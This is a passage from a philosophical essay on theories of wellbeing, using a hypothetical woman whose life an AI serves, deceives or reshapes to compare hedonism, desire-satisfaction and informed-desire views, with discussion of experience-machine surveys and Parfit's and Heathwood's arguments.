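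The most influential challenge came from Felipe De Brigard, who reversed the question in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes the study, he asked three groups of 24 undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a computer program, and then asked whether they wanted to unplug. When he gave no details of the life outside, 46 per cent chose to stay in the machine. When the real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent stayed, and when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 per cent did. De Brigard concluded that people favour the life they already have, real or not. Psychologists call this kind of irrational preference status quo bias.

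The Monaco result is the strangest, because the artist's life is presumably very pleasant, so both a hedonist and anyone who values reality should leave the machine. Half the students stayed anyway, and attachment to a familiar life is a natural explanation. But the group had only 24 people, so the true figure could be anywhere between about 30 and 70 per cent. Basil Smith, a critic of these experiments, also objected to the way they treat relationships. Leaving the machine means losing everyone you know, and it isn't irrational to mind that. In De Brigard's version the machine is also the status quo, so any bias towards the status quo favours staying.

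Weijers tried to remove the bias from both sides with a story about a stranger called Boris. Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and that he had nearly all his best times in the machine. Students had to say what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and friends. About 55 per cent of some 80 students chose the machine. In an earlier round, 60 per cent of 124 students chose it for this Boris, compared with 48 per cent of 93 for a Boris who was only considering entering one. His past in the machine therefore seems to account for only about 12 points. Most of the difference from the original 16 per cent must come from judging for someone else and from other changes to the story. Weijers concludes that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

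Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, thinks the scenario can't test hedonism, because life in the machine is also far more enjoyable for Boris. Someone could choose the machine for him because they think that reality is good for people but that this much pleasure is better. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, similarly treats people's reactions to these cases as calculations of trade-offs and not as verdicts on what is valuable. This seems right. Almost everybody preferred the machine to a prison cell, but that is no reason to think reality is worth nothing to them. Hedonism implies that reality is worth nothing in itself, and a survey can't establish that by offering people a lot of pleasure in exchange for it.

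Other experiments hint at what people are reluctant to lose. Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 29 per cent of participants would use the machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill with a similar effect on their feelings. People on the pill still perceive the real world and live among real people, so participants may have been readier to accept artificial pleasure when it didn't cut them off from either. The study also found that 89 per cent would take a pill that improved their general functioning, which suggests that they didn't much dislike artificial help as such.

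In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) tested the importance of relationships by surveying Americans recruited online. Of 140 people, 42 per cent said that accepting a permanent place in a machine would be best for them. When he told another 101 that all their family and friends had already moved into separate machines, 68 per cent said so. In both versions the machine supplied improved copies of the people they loved. The respondents apparently cared whether the originals were still outside, which a hedonist would see no reason to do. Some may have been thinking of the distress they would cause by leaving, although Weijers had told them to ignore it.

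In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard restates his case and adds risk aversion as another reason people might refuse the machine. He also points to Second Life, an online virtual world in which users find meaning and fulfilment. Second Life is a poor parallel to the machine, though, because its users know they are in a virtual world and meet real people there. Even Nozick thought a shared illusion less objectionable than a private one, though still objectionable.

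The bliss life attracts very little support. Inglis (2021) asked people at a Chinese university about a world in which a machine gives every sentient being constant, heroin-like pleasure, with no virtual world. Only 5.3 per cent thought it a good future that we should desire to achieve. But the others may have found that future repellent without thinking it bad for the beings in it.

### Two lives that feel the same

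People's choices about whether to enter the machine can reflect fear of it, habit or duty, as well as their views about wellbeing. Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, avoids these influences by comparing two lives that feel exactly alike from beginning to end, one in reality and the other in a machine. If hedonism is true, they contain the same amount of wellbeing. But the life in reality seems to contain more, and if it does, hedonism is false. Lin thinks this argument gives us some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't decisively rule it out.

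A hedonist may object that the claim about the two lives assumes that hedonism is false. Lin replies that the true premises of any valid argument guarantee its conclusion, and that this alone doesn't make the argument circular. Someone with no settled theory of wellbeing could compare the two lives and judge one better before seeing what that implies about hedonism.

Rowland gave 81 people a version of this comparison in which Boris would be equally happy in either life, and 73 said he should choose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a grave mistake that Rowland offered no answer such as "it makes no difference". But Rowland did ask people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 indicated that they saw no difference. He adds that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two answers.

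*Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) raises a more serious difficulty, which it calls the freebie problem. Suppose I am 95 per cent sure that hedonism is true. If a real life and a life in the machine are equally pleasant, I lose nothing by choosing the real one, and I have a 5 per cent chance of gaining an extra good. I should therefore choose the real life, and my choice shows only that I am not certain of hedonism. This weakens Rowland's survey, which asked what Boris should do. It weakens Lin's argument less, because someone who is 95 per cent sure of hedonism and is asked to compare the lives, rather than choose between them, should say that they are probably equally good.

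The served and deceived lives, which a hedonist scores equally, are very nearly a pair of this kind. Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek would warn that a real life can look better because it does more for other people, which is a moral consideration. A clean river, for example, is good for everybody downstream. If we leave out the river and suppose that Ada is equally well off in both lives, the only remaining differences are the disc and the letters.

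If Joan's back never hurts and never fails her, it is hard to see why a blocked nerve should be much worse for her than a repaired disc. The case against hedonism here rests mainly on the letters, because for years she confides in a friend who has never read a word she wrote. Nozick's example in 1989 was a person whose friends only pretend to admire his work and whose apparently loving children detest him. Few people, he says, would call that a wonderful life because it feels happy from the inside. The value of contact with reality therefore seems to depend a good deal on what one is in contact with.

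### Explaining the judgement away

A hedonist can admit that the deceived life seems worse but deny that it is worse. Matthew Silverstein argues that our judgements about wellbeing tend to follow our desires, which have been shaped by what makes us happy. People who want to stay in touch with reality generally end up happier than people who pursue happiness directly. Over time, the desire for reality therefore grows stronger and the desire for happiness weaker, until reality seems valuable in itself. Roger Crisp offers an evolutionary explanation. Early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and those who valued accomplishment became better hunters, with more food and higher standing in the group.

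Both explanations make Joan's case hard to judge. Wanting the truth may have made people happier when lies were usually discovered, but the forged letters please her as much as real ones would. A hedonist could compare her desire for real letters to a taste for sugar, which was useful when food was scarce.

Bramble wants more detail on how wanting something for oneself produces the impression that it is good for people in general. He also doubts that he has the desires in question, yet he finds it highly intuitive that plugging in would not be best. Finally, he asks which judgements about wellbeing would survive this argument. That question seems to me the hardest for hedonists. Animals that enjoyed eating and mating left more descendants, so if a judgement is suspect because it was useful to our ancestors, the judgement that pleasure is good is suspect too.

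Silverstein thinks that the desire for happiness may be an exception, but Bramble finds his argument for this underdeveloped. Lin adds that the psychological story wouldn't support hedonism even if it were true. Our values may have evolved because they helped us reproduce, but it doesn't follow that reproducing is the only good, or even that our judgements about its value are especially reliable. These explanations are a reason to be less confident in judgements about wellbeing generally, and I can't see that they leave the hedonist's judgements more credible than the rest.

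### The deceived life and the served life

Lin's modest form of the argument therefore still holds for the deceived life. There is some reason to think that Joan is worse off than she would be with real letters from Ada, although she will never feel the difference. The surveys can't show how much worse off she might be, because a survey like Rowland's would find 100 per cent in favour of reality even if everyone thought it made a life only very slightly better.

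This argument doesn't apply to the served life, whose outcomes are real. Only the complaint about machines living our lives for us still applies, and none of these experiments tested it. Participants chose whether to enter a tank or take a pill, and were never offered a result machine.

Lin's method doesn't easily extend to it either. To isolate the value of doing things oneself, we would need two lives that feel exactly alike and have the same results, except that Joan writes the novel in one and the AI writes it in the other. But writing a novel is itself an experience, so the second life would feel the same only if Joan falsely believed she was writing the book. The lives would then also differ in whether she was deceived. We could instead compare two lives that are equally pleasant but don't feel alike. But if the writer's life then seemed better, it might be because she wrote the book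 or because writing is a richer experience than reading.

So applying Nozick's objection to a life that AI keeps satisfied requires an argument beyond the experience machine. An objective list theorist can try to give one by explaining why achievement is good for people. Joan's simpler objection is that she wanted to write the novel herself.

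## Desire satisfaction and a life of granted requests

A desire theorist can accept Joan's objection in full. She wanted to write a good novel and hasn't, so her life is worse, whether or not writing novels is good for people in general. Yet the AI granted everything she asked for. If wellbeing means getting what you want, a life of granted requests can fall short only because people don't ask for everything they want, or because they request things they don't really want.

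### Requests and wants

People often ask for something only as a means to something else. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) describes a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. The snow comes, but she has had to cancel her trip, so it does her no good. Most desire theorists therefore count only desires for what a person wants for its own sake, called basic or intrinsic desires. Joan asked what was wrong with her second chapter because she wanted to write a good novel. The AI gave her more than she asked for, a faultless chapter, but this brought her no closer to writing a good novel herself.

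People also tend to ask only for what they think is available. If Joan had never heard that anyone could repair a disc, she would have asked for painkillers, even though she wanted a sound back. Asking also spoils some things. For example, an apology you had to request is rarely the one you wanted. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) repeats a remark of Parfit's that someone might make when planning a day with a friend: "I don't want us to do what I want us to do." The speaker wants the friend's wishes to decide the day, which is impossible if the friend always defers to the speaker.

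Heathwood (2014) points out in *Subjective theories of well-being* that economists like desire theories partly because people's choices seem to reveal what they want. An AI that infers Joan's wants from her requests relies on the same assumption, and it will miss anything she still wants but has stopped asking for.

Whether Joan feels fulfilled is a separate matter. The clean river fulfils her desire even on days when she doesn't think about it.

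### Adding up Joan's wants

Parfit describes a simple way to score a life. Give each fulfilled desire a positive number and each frustrated one a negative number, in proportion to its strength, and add them up:

wellbeing = total strength of fulfilled desires − total strength of frustrated desires

He calls theories that use this rule summative. The table applies the rule to the five lives. The third column lowers the strength of the two wants that no servant can grant from 8 to 7, and the last column keeps them at 8 but subtracts nothing for frustration.

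| Life | Parfit's sum | Sum if the two wants have strength 7 | Sum if frustration counts for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served | 40 − 16 = 24 | 26 | 40 |
| Deceived | 25 − 15 − 16 = −6 | −4 | 25 |
| Reshaped | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Striving | 25 − 15 + 16 = 26 | 24 | 41 |
| Bliss | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The bliss life came first under hedonism but does badly under desire satisfaction, because Joan wants so little in it. The deceived life, which was level with the served life under hedonism, is now 30 points below it.

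The served and striving lives score almost the same, and their order reverses if Joan's wants to do things for herself and to have someone love her freely are each one point weaker. Each point of strength subtracts 2 from the served life, where both wants go unmet, and adds 2 to the striving life, where both are met, so the lives tie at a strength of 7.5. Whether Joan loses anything by being served therefore depends on how strong these two wants are. If each had a strength of only 3, the served life would score higher, 34 to 16, and a desire theorist would have no grounds for saying that she ought to care more. Nobody can measure wants to within half a point, so a desire theorist can't reach a firm verdict on Joan's case as described.

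The minus signs are also open to question. Parfit assumes that if getting what you want is good for you, then failing to get it is bad for you. Heathwood once assumed this too but now treats it as a matter for debate. On another view, an unmet want is merely a missing good, and what is bad for people is getting something they hate. As the last column shows, this view wouldn't change the order of the served and striving lives, since they contain the same ten wants, but it would greatly raise the deceived life's score. On Parfit's rule, someone who wants nothing scores zero, so deceived Joan, at −6, would have been better off with no wants. That is hard to believe of a woman who feels well for eighty years. A desire theorist could reply that the table leaves out many small wants, such as her wish, during each pleasant hour, to be feeling as she does.

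Time raises another difficulty. *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood's 2005 paper, requires a person to have the wanted thing while still wanting it, and the benefit depends on how long the two overlap. Suppose striving Joan starts wanting to have written a novel at 25 and finishes one at 60. If frustration counts by the year as well, her want goes unmet for 35 years, which lowers her score by 280, and is met for 20, which raises it by 160. She still does better than served Joan, who loses 440 on the same want. But on this way of counting, a long struggle lowers striving Joan's score in every year before it succeeds, whereas someone whose servant meets each want as soon as it arises never has those losses.

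### Wants about strangers and rivers

The scores so far count everything Joan wants, including the clean river. Parfit calls this the Unrestricted Theory and rejects it using an example. He imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and strongly wanting this person to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit ever hearing of it. The theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible.

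Some desire theorists accept the conclusion and say that the benefit is small. But it would not stay small if people had powerful AIs to carry out their requests. Suppose Joan spends an afternoon reading about ten thousand sick strangers and comes to want each of them to recover, with each desire having a strength of 5. If she asks an AI to cure them all and it does, her wellbeing score rises by 50,000, even if she never hears about them again. Her request would be a very good one, but it is very hard to believe that she is the main beneficiary.

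Parfit's alternative, the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life. He imagines being an exile who can never learn what becomes of his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, that isn't bad for him on this theory, terrible as it is. But if their lives go wrong because he brought them up badly, his life has gone worse, since he strongly wanted to be a successful parent. He adds that this is true even if their lives go wrong after he dies. If his ignorance makes no difference, his death can't either, since it only ensures that he never finds out.

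Someone might try to avoid the restriction by wanting to live the life of a person whose children flourish. Parfit replies that this is not really a desire about one's own life. When Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true that Confucius lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius.

So the river counts towards Joan's wellbeing only if she wants to have helped clean it, and not if she merely wants it to be clean. She may well want both, since she pays for the work. If so, she has failed at something in the deceived life, because her money achieved nothing.

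The Success Theory also counts Joan's wish not to be deceived, because that wish is about her own life. The table left this wish out. If its strength is 8, including it would add 8 to the served life and subtract 8 from the deceived one, widening the gap from 30 to 46.

Heathwood thinks the restriction excludes too much. Some people want their team to win as much as they want anything for themselves, and it seems good for them when it does, although the desire isn't about their own lives. One way to include the team but not the stranger is to count a desire only if the person knows how it turned out. In *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, Forrester (2023) says that whether to require this awareness is one of the most important choices a desire theorist makes. If the requirement applies to frustration as well as fulfilment, Joan's three false beliefs count neither for nor against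 her, and the deceived life scores 25 − 16 = 9. Ada's forged letters neither benefit nor harm her. The same version implies that an affair doesn't harm a husband or wife who never learns of it, which many people will find as hard to accept as the benefit to Parfit.

In *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, Barrett (2025) makes a newer proposal, that we want things for somebody's sake, and that something is good for me to the extent that I want it for my own sake. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, even if the strength and object of the desire are exactly the same. The proposal explains the cases of the team and the stranger without a knowledge requirement. It also allows for wanting something partly for one's own sake. If 2 of the 5 points of Joan's desire for a clean river are for her own sake, the served life scores 21 instead of 24.

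Barrett's answer seems the best of the three, but it treats for whose sake a person desires something as a basic fact that we can't explain in other terms. People may also often be unable to say for whose sake they desire something. Joan, for example, has probably never asked herself how much of her concern for the river is for her own sake.

### A supplier that creates the want

Parfit's main objection to summative theories, which add up desires, is an imagined case. He tells someone who accepts such a theory that he will make her life go better, then injects her with an addictive drug. From then on, she wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if she doesn't satisfy it within an hour. This never happens, because he gives her ample supplies. The injections and their after-effects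 are also neither pleasant nor painful, and she spends the rest of each day as she did before.

She would rather not become addicted and will always regret it, but these desires are probably much weaker than the desire for an injection that she wakes up with each morning. If each morning's desire has a strength of 9, satisfying it for a year adds 3,285 to her score. If her regret has a strength of 5 and we count it afresh every day, it takes away 1,825. The rule therefore implies that Parfit has benefited her considerably, which he thinks is absurd.

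The drug supplier created a want that he could meet from stock, so he never needed to find out what his customer already wanted. The reshaped life gets its 60 points in the same way. It scores 16 points more than the served life because two frustrated wants are removed, and another 20 because the AI adds four new wants that it can easily grant. An AI built to maximise Joan's score on this rule would have reason to keep adding such wants.

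Parfit shows that we can't fix the rule by ignoring any desire that the person would rather not have. Someone in great pain strongly wants the pain to stop, and she would also rather not have that desire, because without it she wouldn't be in pain. If we ignored the desire, the theory would imply that great pain can't be bad for her.

Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict has a global preference not to be an addict. Her cravings are local preferences, and she has already taken them into account in deciding what kind of life she would prefer.

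This could change Joan's scores greatly. The two wants that no servant can grant look global, since they concern what she does with her life and whom she shares it with. If we count only these two, the served life scores −16 and the striving life 16, whereas before they were almost tied. But she may also have a general desire to live without pain, and that looks global too. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, complains that Parfit never makes the category clear. Strictly speaking, even his hope of becoming a philosopher wasn't about his whole life, and each injection is a part of the addict's life that she can consider as a whole.

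The global theory is also less helpful for judging the reshaped life than the addict's, because reshaped Joan is quite happy with her condition, while the addict regrets hers. Unless the theory also takes into account how Joan came by her preferences, it gives no reason to object to the change.

Heathwood thinks the addiction case fails anyway. Parfit himself holds that people enjoy an experience if they want it while they are having it. So if the addict wants the injection while it is happening, she must enjoy it, although Parfit stipulates that she doesn't. And if she enjoys it and it has no bad effects, her habit is much like a daily apple or a morning coffee. She still wishes she didn't have the habit, but Heathwood compares her to someone whose severe religious upbringing makes her disapprove of her own innocent pleasures. It would be best for that person to lose the disapproval, but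 if she can't, she is still better off with the pleasures.

Parfit's other case against summative theories was the choice between fifty superb years and an endless life that is barely worth living. Heathwood replies with a series of lives that starts with the fifty years. Each later life is twice as long as the one before and 95 per cent as good in each year. Each step seems to be an improvement, but after ninety steps the years are only about a hundredth as good as they were at the start. If each life is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first. Anyone who still prefers the fifty years has to say at which step the improvement stopped. Appealing to global preferences doesn't help, since most people would prefer the longer life at each of the early steps.

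### Desires from lives not lived

When Parfit compared an evening at a party with an evening of *King Lear*, he counted the desires he would have had on either evening, not only those he actually had. By the same rule, Joan could always be glad of the life in which AI serves her and still have missed a better life of striving. To find out whether she has, we score each life by the desires she would have in it and compare the totals.

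To test this method, Heathwood imagines a billionaire who offers you a new life. You would move to a city that doesn't appeal to you, take up a career that bores you, and never see your family or friends again. But a drug would gradually make you want all of it and stop you missing what you had lost, and far more of your desires would be fulfilled than if you had stayed. Few people would consider the offer, yet Parfit's rule implies that the new life would be better for them.

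Heathwood accepts this and would still refuse. This is consistent, because a person may have reason to care about more than what is best for her. For example, she may reasonably stay for the sake of her friends, even if she would be better off forgetting them.

Alternatively, we could judge every possible life by the wants the person actually has. Suppose reshaped Joan keeps her original eight grantable wants and the AI still meets them. By the standards of served Joan, who also wants the novel and the freely given love, the reshaped life scores 40 − 16 = 24, the same as her own. By the standards of reshaped Joan, it scores 60, while the served life scores only 20 if it lacks the four new things she now wants. So reshaping Joan would be a great improvement if the AI did it, but no improvement if it didn't. The theory can't guide the AI's choice if its answer depends on that choice.

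Heathwood's more ordinary example supports the same conclusion. Someone has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it if she did. It is odd to say that her usual dull meal is better for her just because she wants it now. Parfit's rule seems right about the meal. The difficulty is that it treats the billionaire's drug as just another way of acquiring a taste.

### Being satisfied with one's life

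Served Joan might object that these calculations ignore her own opinion of her life. She might rate her overall satisfaction with it at 9 out of 10. According to the life-satisfaction theory, wellbeing consists in this overall judgement. Philosophers seldom discuss the theory, but it is quite influential. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by people's answers to such questions about their lives, and the British Treasury uses life satisfaction as its main measure when it appraises policies in terms of wellbeing.

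In *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, Plant (2025) argues that the life satisfaction theory is Parfit's global desire theory under another name. You judge how your life is going by comparing it with how you want it to go overall, and there seems to be no other way to judge it. Plant then argues that the theory is implausible.

The first problem is that the theory lets people's wellbeing depend on a whim. If you are the authority on how well your life is going, you can make it go as well as possible just by deciding that it does. Plant calls this "automaximisation" in an earlier paper, *Life satisfaction and its discontents*. Some philosophers, such as Wayne Sumner, require the judgement to be well informed and free from manipulation. Deceived Joan would fail that test if she would be less satisfied on learning about the letters. But someone could still meet the requirement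 while basing their judgement on a silly but true reason, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Plant reports having decided to judge his own life as going maximally well. If the theory were right, governments could stop trying to make people healthier or richer and persuade them to give higher scores instead. A persuasive AI could do this far more easily than it could repair Joan's disc.

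His second objection is that many creatures can't judge their lives as a whole. A dog can't, so if wellbeing consists in such judgements, setting a dog on fire doesn't make its life go worse. Saying that wellbeing is pleasure for dogs and life satisfaction for people doesn't help much, because a tiny difference in intelligence would then change what is good for a creature. At some point in our ancestry, there would have been a creature just able to judge its life whose parents were not quite able to judge theirs.

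The second objection is strong, and it applies to Parfit's global theory as much as to life satisfaction. The first applies mainly to life satisfaction. Plant points out that you can't fulfil a desire to go to Tahiti by deciding that you have been there. Nor can Joan fulfil her desire to write a good novel by deciding that she has written one, however global that desire is. She could only stop wanting to write one, and people can't usually do that at will. Her score of 9 reflects what she thinks of her life, but on a global desire theory she could give that score and still lack what she most wants. Plant invites readers who doubt that the two theories are the same to look for an objection that affects only one of them, and the first objection appears to do so.

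### Genuine attraction

Heathwood's 2019 paper, the strongest recent defence of simple desire theory, distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, you want something if you are disposed to try to get it. In the other sense, you want something if you are genuinely attracted to it, so that the prospect appeals to you and you view it with some enthusiasm. Someone who gives up a walk on a fine day to sit with a depressed acquaintance wants to make the visit only in the behavioural sense. Heathwood holds that only genuine attraction matters to wellbeing. He doesn't restrict the theory to global desires, informed desires or desires about oneself.

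The clearest illustration is the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees, though he doesn't enjoy the music and has no purpose in doing it. It would be odd to say that turning on each radio makes his life a little better. Heathwood thinks Parfit's addict is probably like this, in which case her injections do her no good, which is consistent with a summative theory. If the drug does appeal to her every morning and has no bad effects, it benefits her, just as a friend benefits us by introducing us to a new hobby.

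The distinction also explains how people can act against their own interests while doing what they most want. If you let a friend have the last slice of pizza when you badly want it, you might make the same choice again. But you have still given something up, because the slice was what attracted you. An ex-smoker who resists cigarettes for a month gets what he most wants at every moment, in the behavioural sense, but he has a miserable month because only smoking attracts him.

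An AI that grants requests fulfils behavioural desires, because requesting something is a way of trying to get it. It could grant every request from the radio man, or from a woman who always asks for the smaller share, without doing either of them any good. Similarly, Joan may have kept asking for the news every morning for years after it stopped interesting her.

Heathwood argues that we should count only attraction because doing so gives the right answer in cases like these. He adds that it fits what he considers the best motivation for desire theories, Peter Railton's idea that what is good for a person must be something she could find "in some degree compelling or attractive". A rival might object that a being with aims but no enthusiasm would surely be better off achieving those aims. Heathwood replies that people who think so are imagining Spock, who does have feelings. A being that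 really didn't mind whether it won or lost would play chess as IBM's Deep Blue did, and would not benefit from winning. This reply seems right, and it makes his theory considerably more plausible than one that counts everything people try to get.

The desire-satisfaction theory is less reassuring about an AI that creates wants. In his 2005 paper, Heathwood considers someone who buys a gadget after watching late-night advertisements. If he stops wanting the gadget when it arrives, he gains nothing, because he never has it while he wants it. But if he is pleased with it and stays pleased, Heathwood says it has made him better off, even though an advertisement created the want. By the same reasoning, the reshaped life keeps its 60 points as long as all twelve of Joan's wants really attract her. A critic of that score has to show that something is wrong with how she got those wants.

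Heathwood's distinction also affects the comparison between the served and striving lives, because Joan's desire to write a novel could be of either kind. She may long to be at her desk, or she may only believe that a person like her ought to have written something. If her attraction to each of the two things no servant can give her is only 4, the served life scores 32 and the striving life 18. We can't tell from her requests which kind of desire she has, because she never asks for either thing, and after thirty years of meaning to write the book, she may not know either.

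## Informed desires and desires that AI has shaped

Joan has never spent a year at a desk or read a review of her own book, so her wish to write a novel may rest on a poor idea of what that is like. Many desire theorists would count only the desires she would have if she knew the relevant facts. Others add a second test, based on where a desire came from. The first test matters most for the served life, and the second for the reshaped life, in which the AI decided what Joan would want.

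### Wanting with the facts in view

People can strongly want things that are no good for them. Heathwood imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. To deal with such cases, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered identifying a person's good with what he would desire if he had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. The forecast has to include emotions because someone may know that doctors work night shifts without knowing how the thousandth one feels. Sidgwick did not ultimately accept this view, but it inspired John Rawls, who held that a person's good is the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection on all the facts.

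Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), turned the forecast into a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, while nobody praises, blames or pushes them. Brandt counted the desires that survive this process as rational and the rest as irrational. A man who fears all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose the fear by dwelling on how rarely dogs bite. Brandt accepted that a desire no information can change counts as rational, however it began.

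In *Constructive Alignment*, a proposal for governing how AI changes what people want, Kanwal and Tran (2026) mention their earlier finding that mistaken folk theories can shape students' preferences about their education. When the students' beliefs were corrected, their preferences changed too.

Both versions have trouble with acquired tastes. James Griffin pointed out that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but giving it to him now would not benefit him. Peter Railton's version therefore asks what a fully informed Griffin would want the actual Griffin to want. The informed Griffin may love caviar and still recommend something else to his uneducated self. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati, explains that on such accounts "What is good for me?" means "What would my fully informed self have me pursue?"

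The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case of an orphan monk to show why people want such a test. He has trained since early childhood and led a very sheltered life. He can stay in the monastery or leave to become a cook or a gardener, and he stays because he has no idea what either alternative would be like. Life as a cook or a gardener might well have been better for him.

The monk is a problem mainly for global theories, which rely on his preference among whole lives. A summative theory can count the desires he would have as a gardener, so it can imply that he should have left without needing an information test. Heathwood also thinks a simple desire theory can handle the pie, because eating it is good in itself for someone who wants it that much, but the illness will frustrate many of his other desires. The information test is therefore most useful to theorists who ask which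 life a person prefers, since people must form that preference before they know what most of the lives are like. Joan's preference between being served and striving is an example.

### The grass-counter

A well-informed person can still want to spend her life on something that seems a waste. In a case that Rawls made famous, a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. She has made no mistake and has no neurosis, so the informed-desire theory implies that counting grass is the best life for her.

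Some philosophers, including Rawls, accept that counting grass can be good for someone who still wants to do it when fully informed. Heathwood notes that this is easier to accept once we remember that a life can be good for the person living it without being admirable or excellent. Those who claim that nobody who was really informed would want to count grass can't defend the claim by defining an informed person as someone who wants the right things, which Heathwood calls "closet objectivism". The theory has to describe the informed person in neutral terms, and a mathematician who can vividly imagine the theorems she will never prove may still prefer to count grass. Cruel desires can also pass the test, since someone who enjoys torturing kittens may know exactly what the kittens feel.

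An informed Joan might therefore know everything about writing and still prefer coffee, good news and lunch with a friend to the novel.

### One mind and many lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare lives fairly, the informed self must know what each is like from the inside, and descriptions don't convey that. If she instead lives the lives one after another and remembers the earlier ones, she can't experience the later ones as other people would. Sobel's example is the life of an Amish woman who doesn't know what the wider society offers. Someone who remembers many other lives can't find out what living in that ignorance is like.

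Suppose she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. She has many verdicts from many points of view and needs some way to combine them, which the facts about the lives don't provide. The same difficulty arises for Joan, because part of the experience of striving is not knowing whether the book will be any good. If she knows that it will be good, she can remember that doubt without still feeling it.

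Rosati adds that what people can take in depends on their character. A timid man can't fully learn what boldness is like while he remains timid. A self that could appreciate every possible life might therefore be so unlike Joan that she would have no reason to defer to it. Rosati also argues that people ask what kind of person to be, and that their ideals may conflict with their current motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, takes Rosati to think that full-information accounts can't properly address this question because they identify a person with her current motives. Beaulieu replies that personal ideals are among those motives. This seems right about Joan, whose informed self would consider her wish to be someone who finishes a book. But that self might still be too unlike Joan for her to have reason to defer to it.

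The informed self also need not be kind. Heathwood suggests that it might find the actual person's ignorance and poor taste so pathetic that it wished her ill. Richard Arneson responds by stipulating that its only aim is the person's wellbeing, but Heathwood objects that this is circular, because it defines what is good for Joan as whatever someone who wanted what is good for Joan would want for her. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, raises a different problem for Railton. The informed self can't reasonably want Joan to have a desire that would be irrational for her, so its advice depends on what it could reliably tell her. If it knew that ten years of work would produce a good novel but couldn't convince her, it might have to recommend giving up.

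In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, David Velleman objects that there is no single vivid way to represent a fact. A table, a photograph and a story can present the same facts and move the same person differently, so there are several answers to what she would want if she vividly appreciated them. Psychologists have found something similar on a small scale. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survived than when they read how many died, although the probabilities were identical. Other studies found that people's preferences depend on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or price them.

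This gives whoever provides the information a good deal of power. If Joan asks her AI what a writer's life is like, it could describe only the good mornings or only the bad ones without saying anything false. Its choice of examples might settle what she wants.

The idea of an informed desire is still useful despite these objections. Nearly every way of informing the monk might lead him to the garden, and a theory can admit that some pairs of lives have no definite order, just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Imagining a far more powerful mind that could hold a thousand lives at once might answer Sobel, but such a mind would be even more of a stranger to Joan. The objections are most serious when two lives are close, as Joan's served and striving lives are, with scores of 24 and 26.

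### Desires that nobody has

Suppose the monk would want to garden if he were informed, but he never actually wants to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a desire theorist can't say that gardening would benefit him, because it would satisfy none of his actual desires. Someone who still says it would benefit him holds an objective-list theory and uses informed desire only to find out what is on the list.

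This leaves the desire theorist with a dilemma. If a benefit requires an actual desire, the theory can discount desires that a person would lose if he were better informed, but it can't count desires that he would gain. The monk then gains nothing from the garden until he comes to want it. If a hypothetical desire is enough, the theory can count the garden as good for him, but it loses much of its appeal. People liked desire theories because it seemed that nothing could be good for someone who was completely indifferent to it.

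The encyclopedia's label is perhaps too strong, because this list, unlike an ordinary objective list, would vary with each person's psychology. But the monk could complain that either list includes things he doesn't want.

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why a desire theorist would correct desires at all. We check a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a weak battery wouldn't matter. Likewise, if things are good for us because we desire them, it is unclear why uninformed desires should count for less. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel defends correcting desires. One of his examples is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't realise that they are incompatible. She wants a marriage she can't have, and better information would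 show her what she thinks of the marriage she would actually get.

That is a good reason to correct mistakes about the thing a person wants, but it doesn't tell us how much else she needs to know. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on aligning AI and institutions with what people value, argues that preferences can't themselves determine what counts as "full information", so theorists have to bring in a standard from elsewhere. The standard is fairly obvious for the woman and her sweetheart, but it is much less obvious whether Joan needs to know only what writing a novel is like, or also what it is like not to care about novels.

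### What an informed Joan would want

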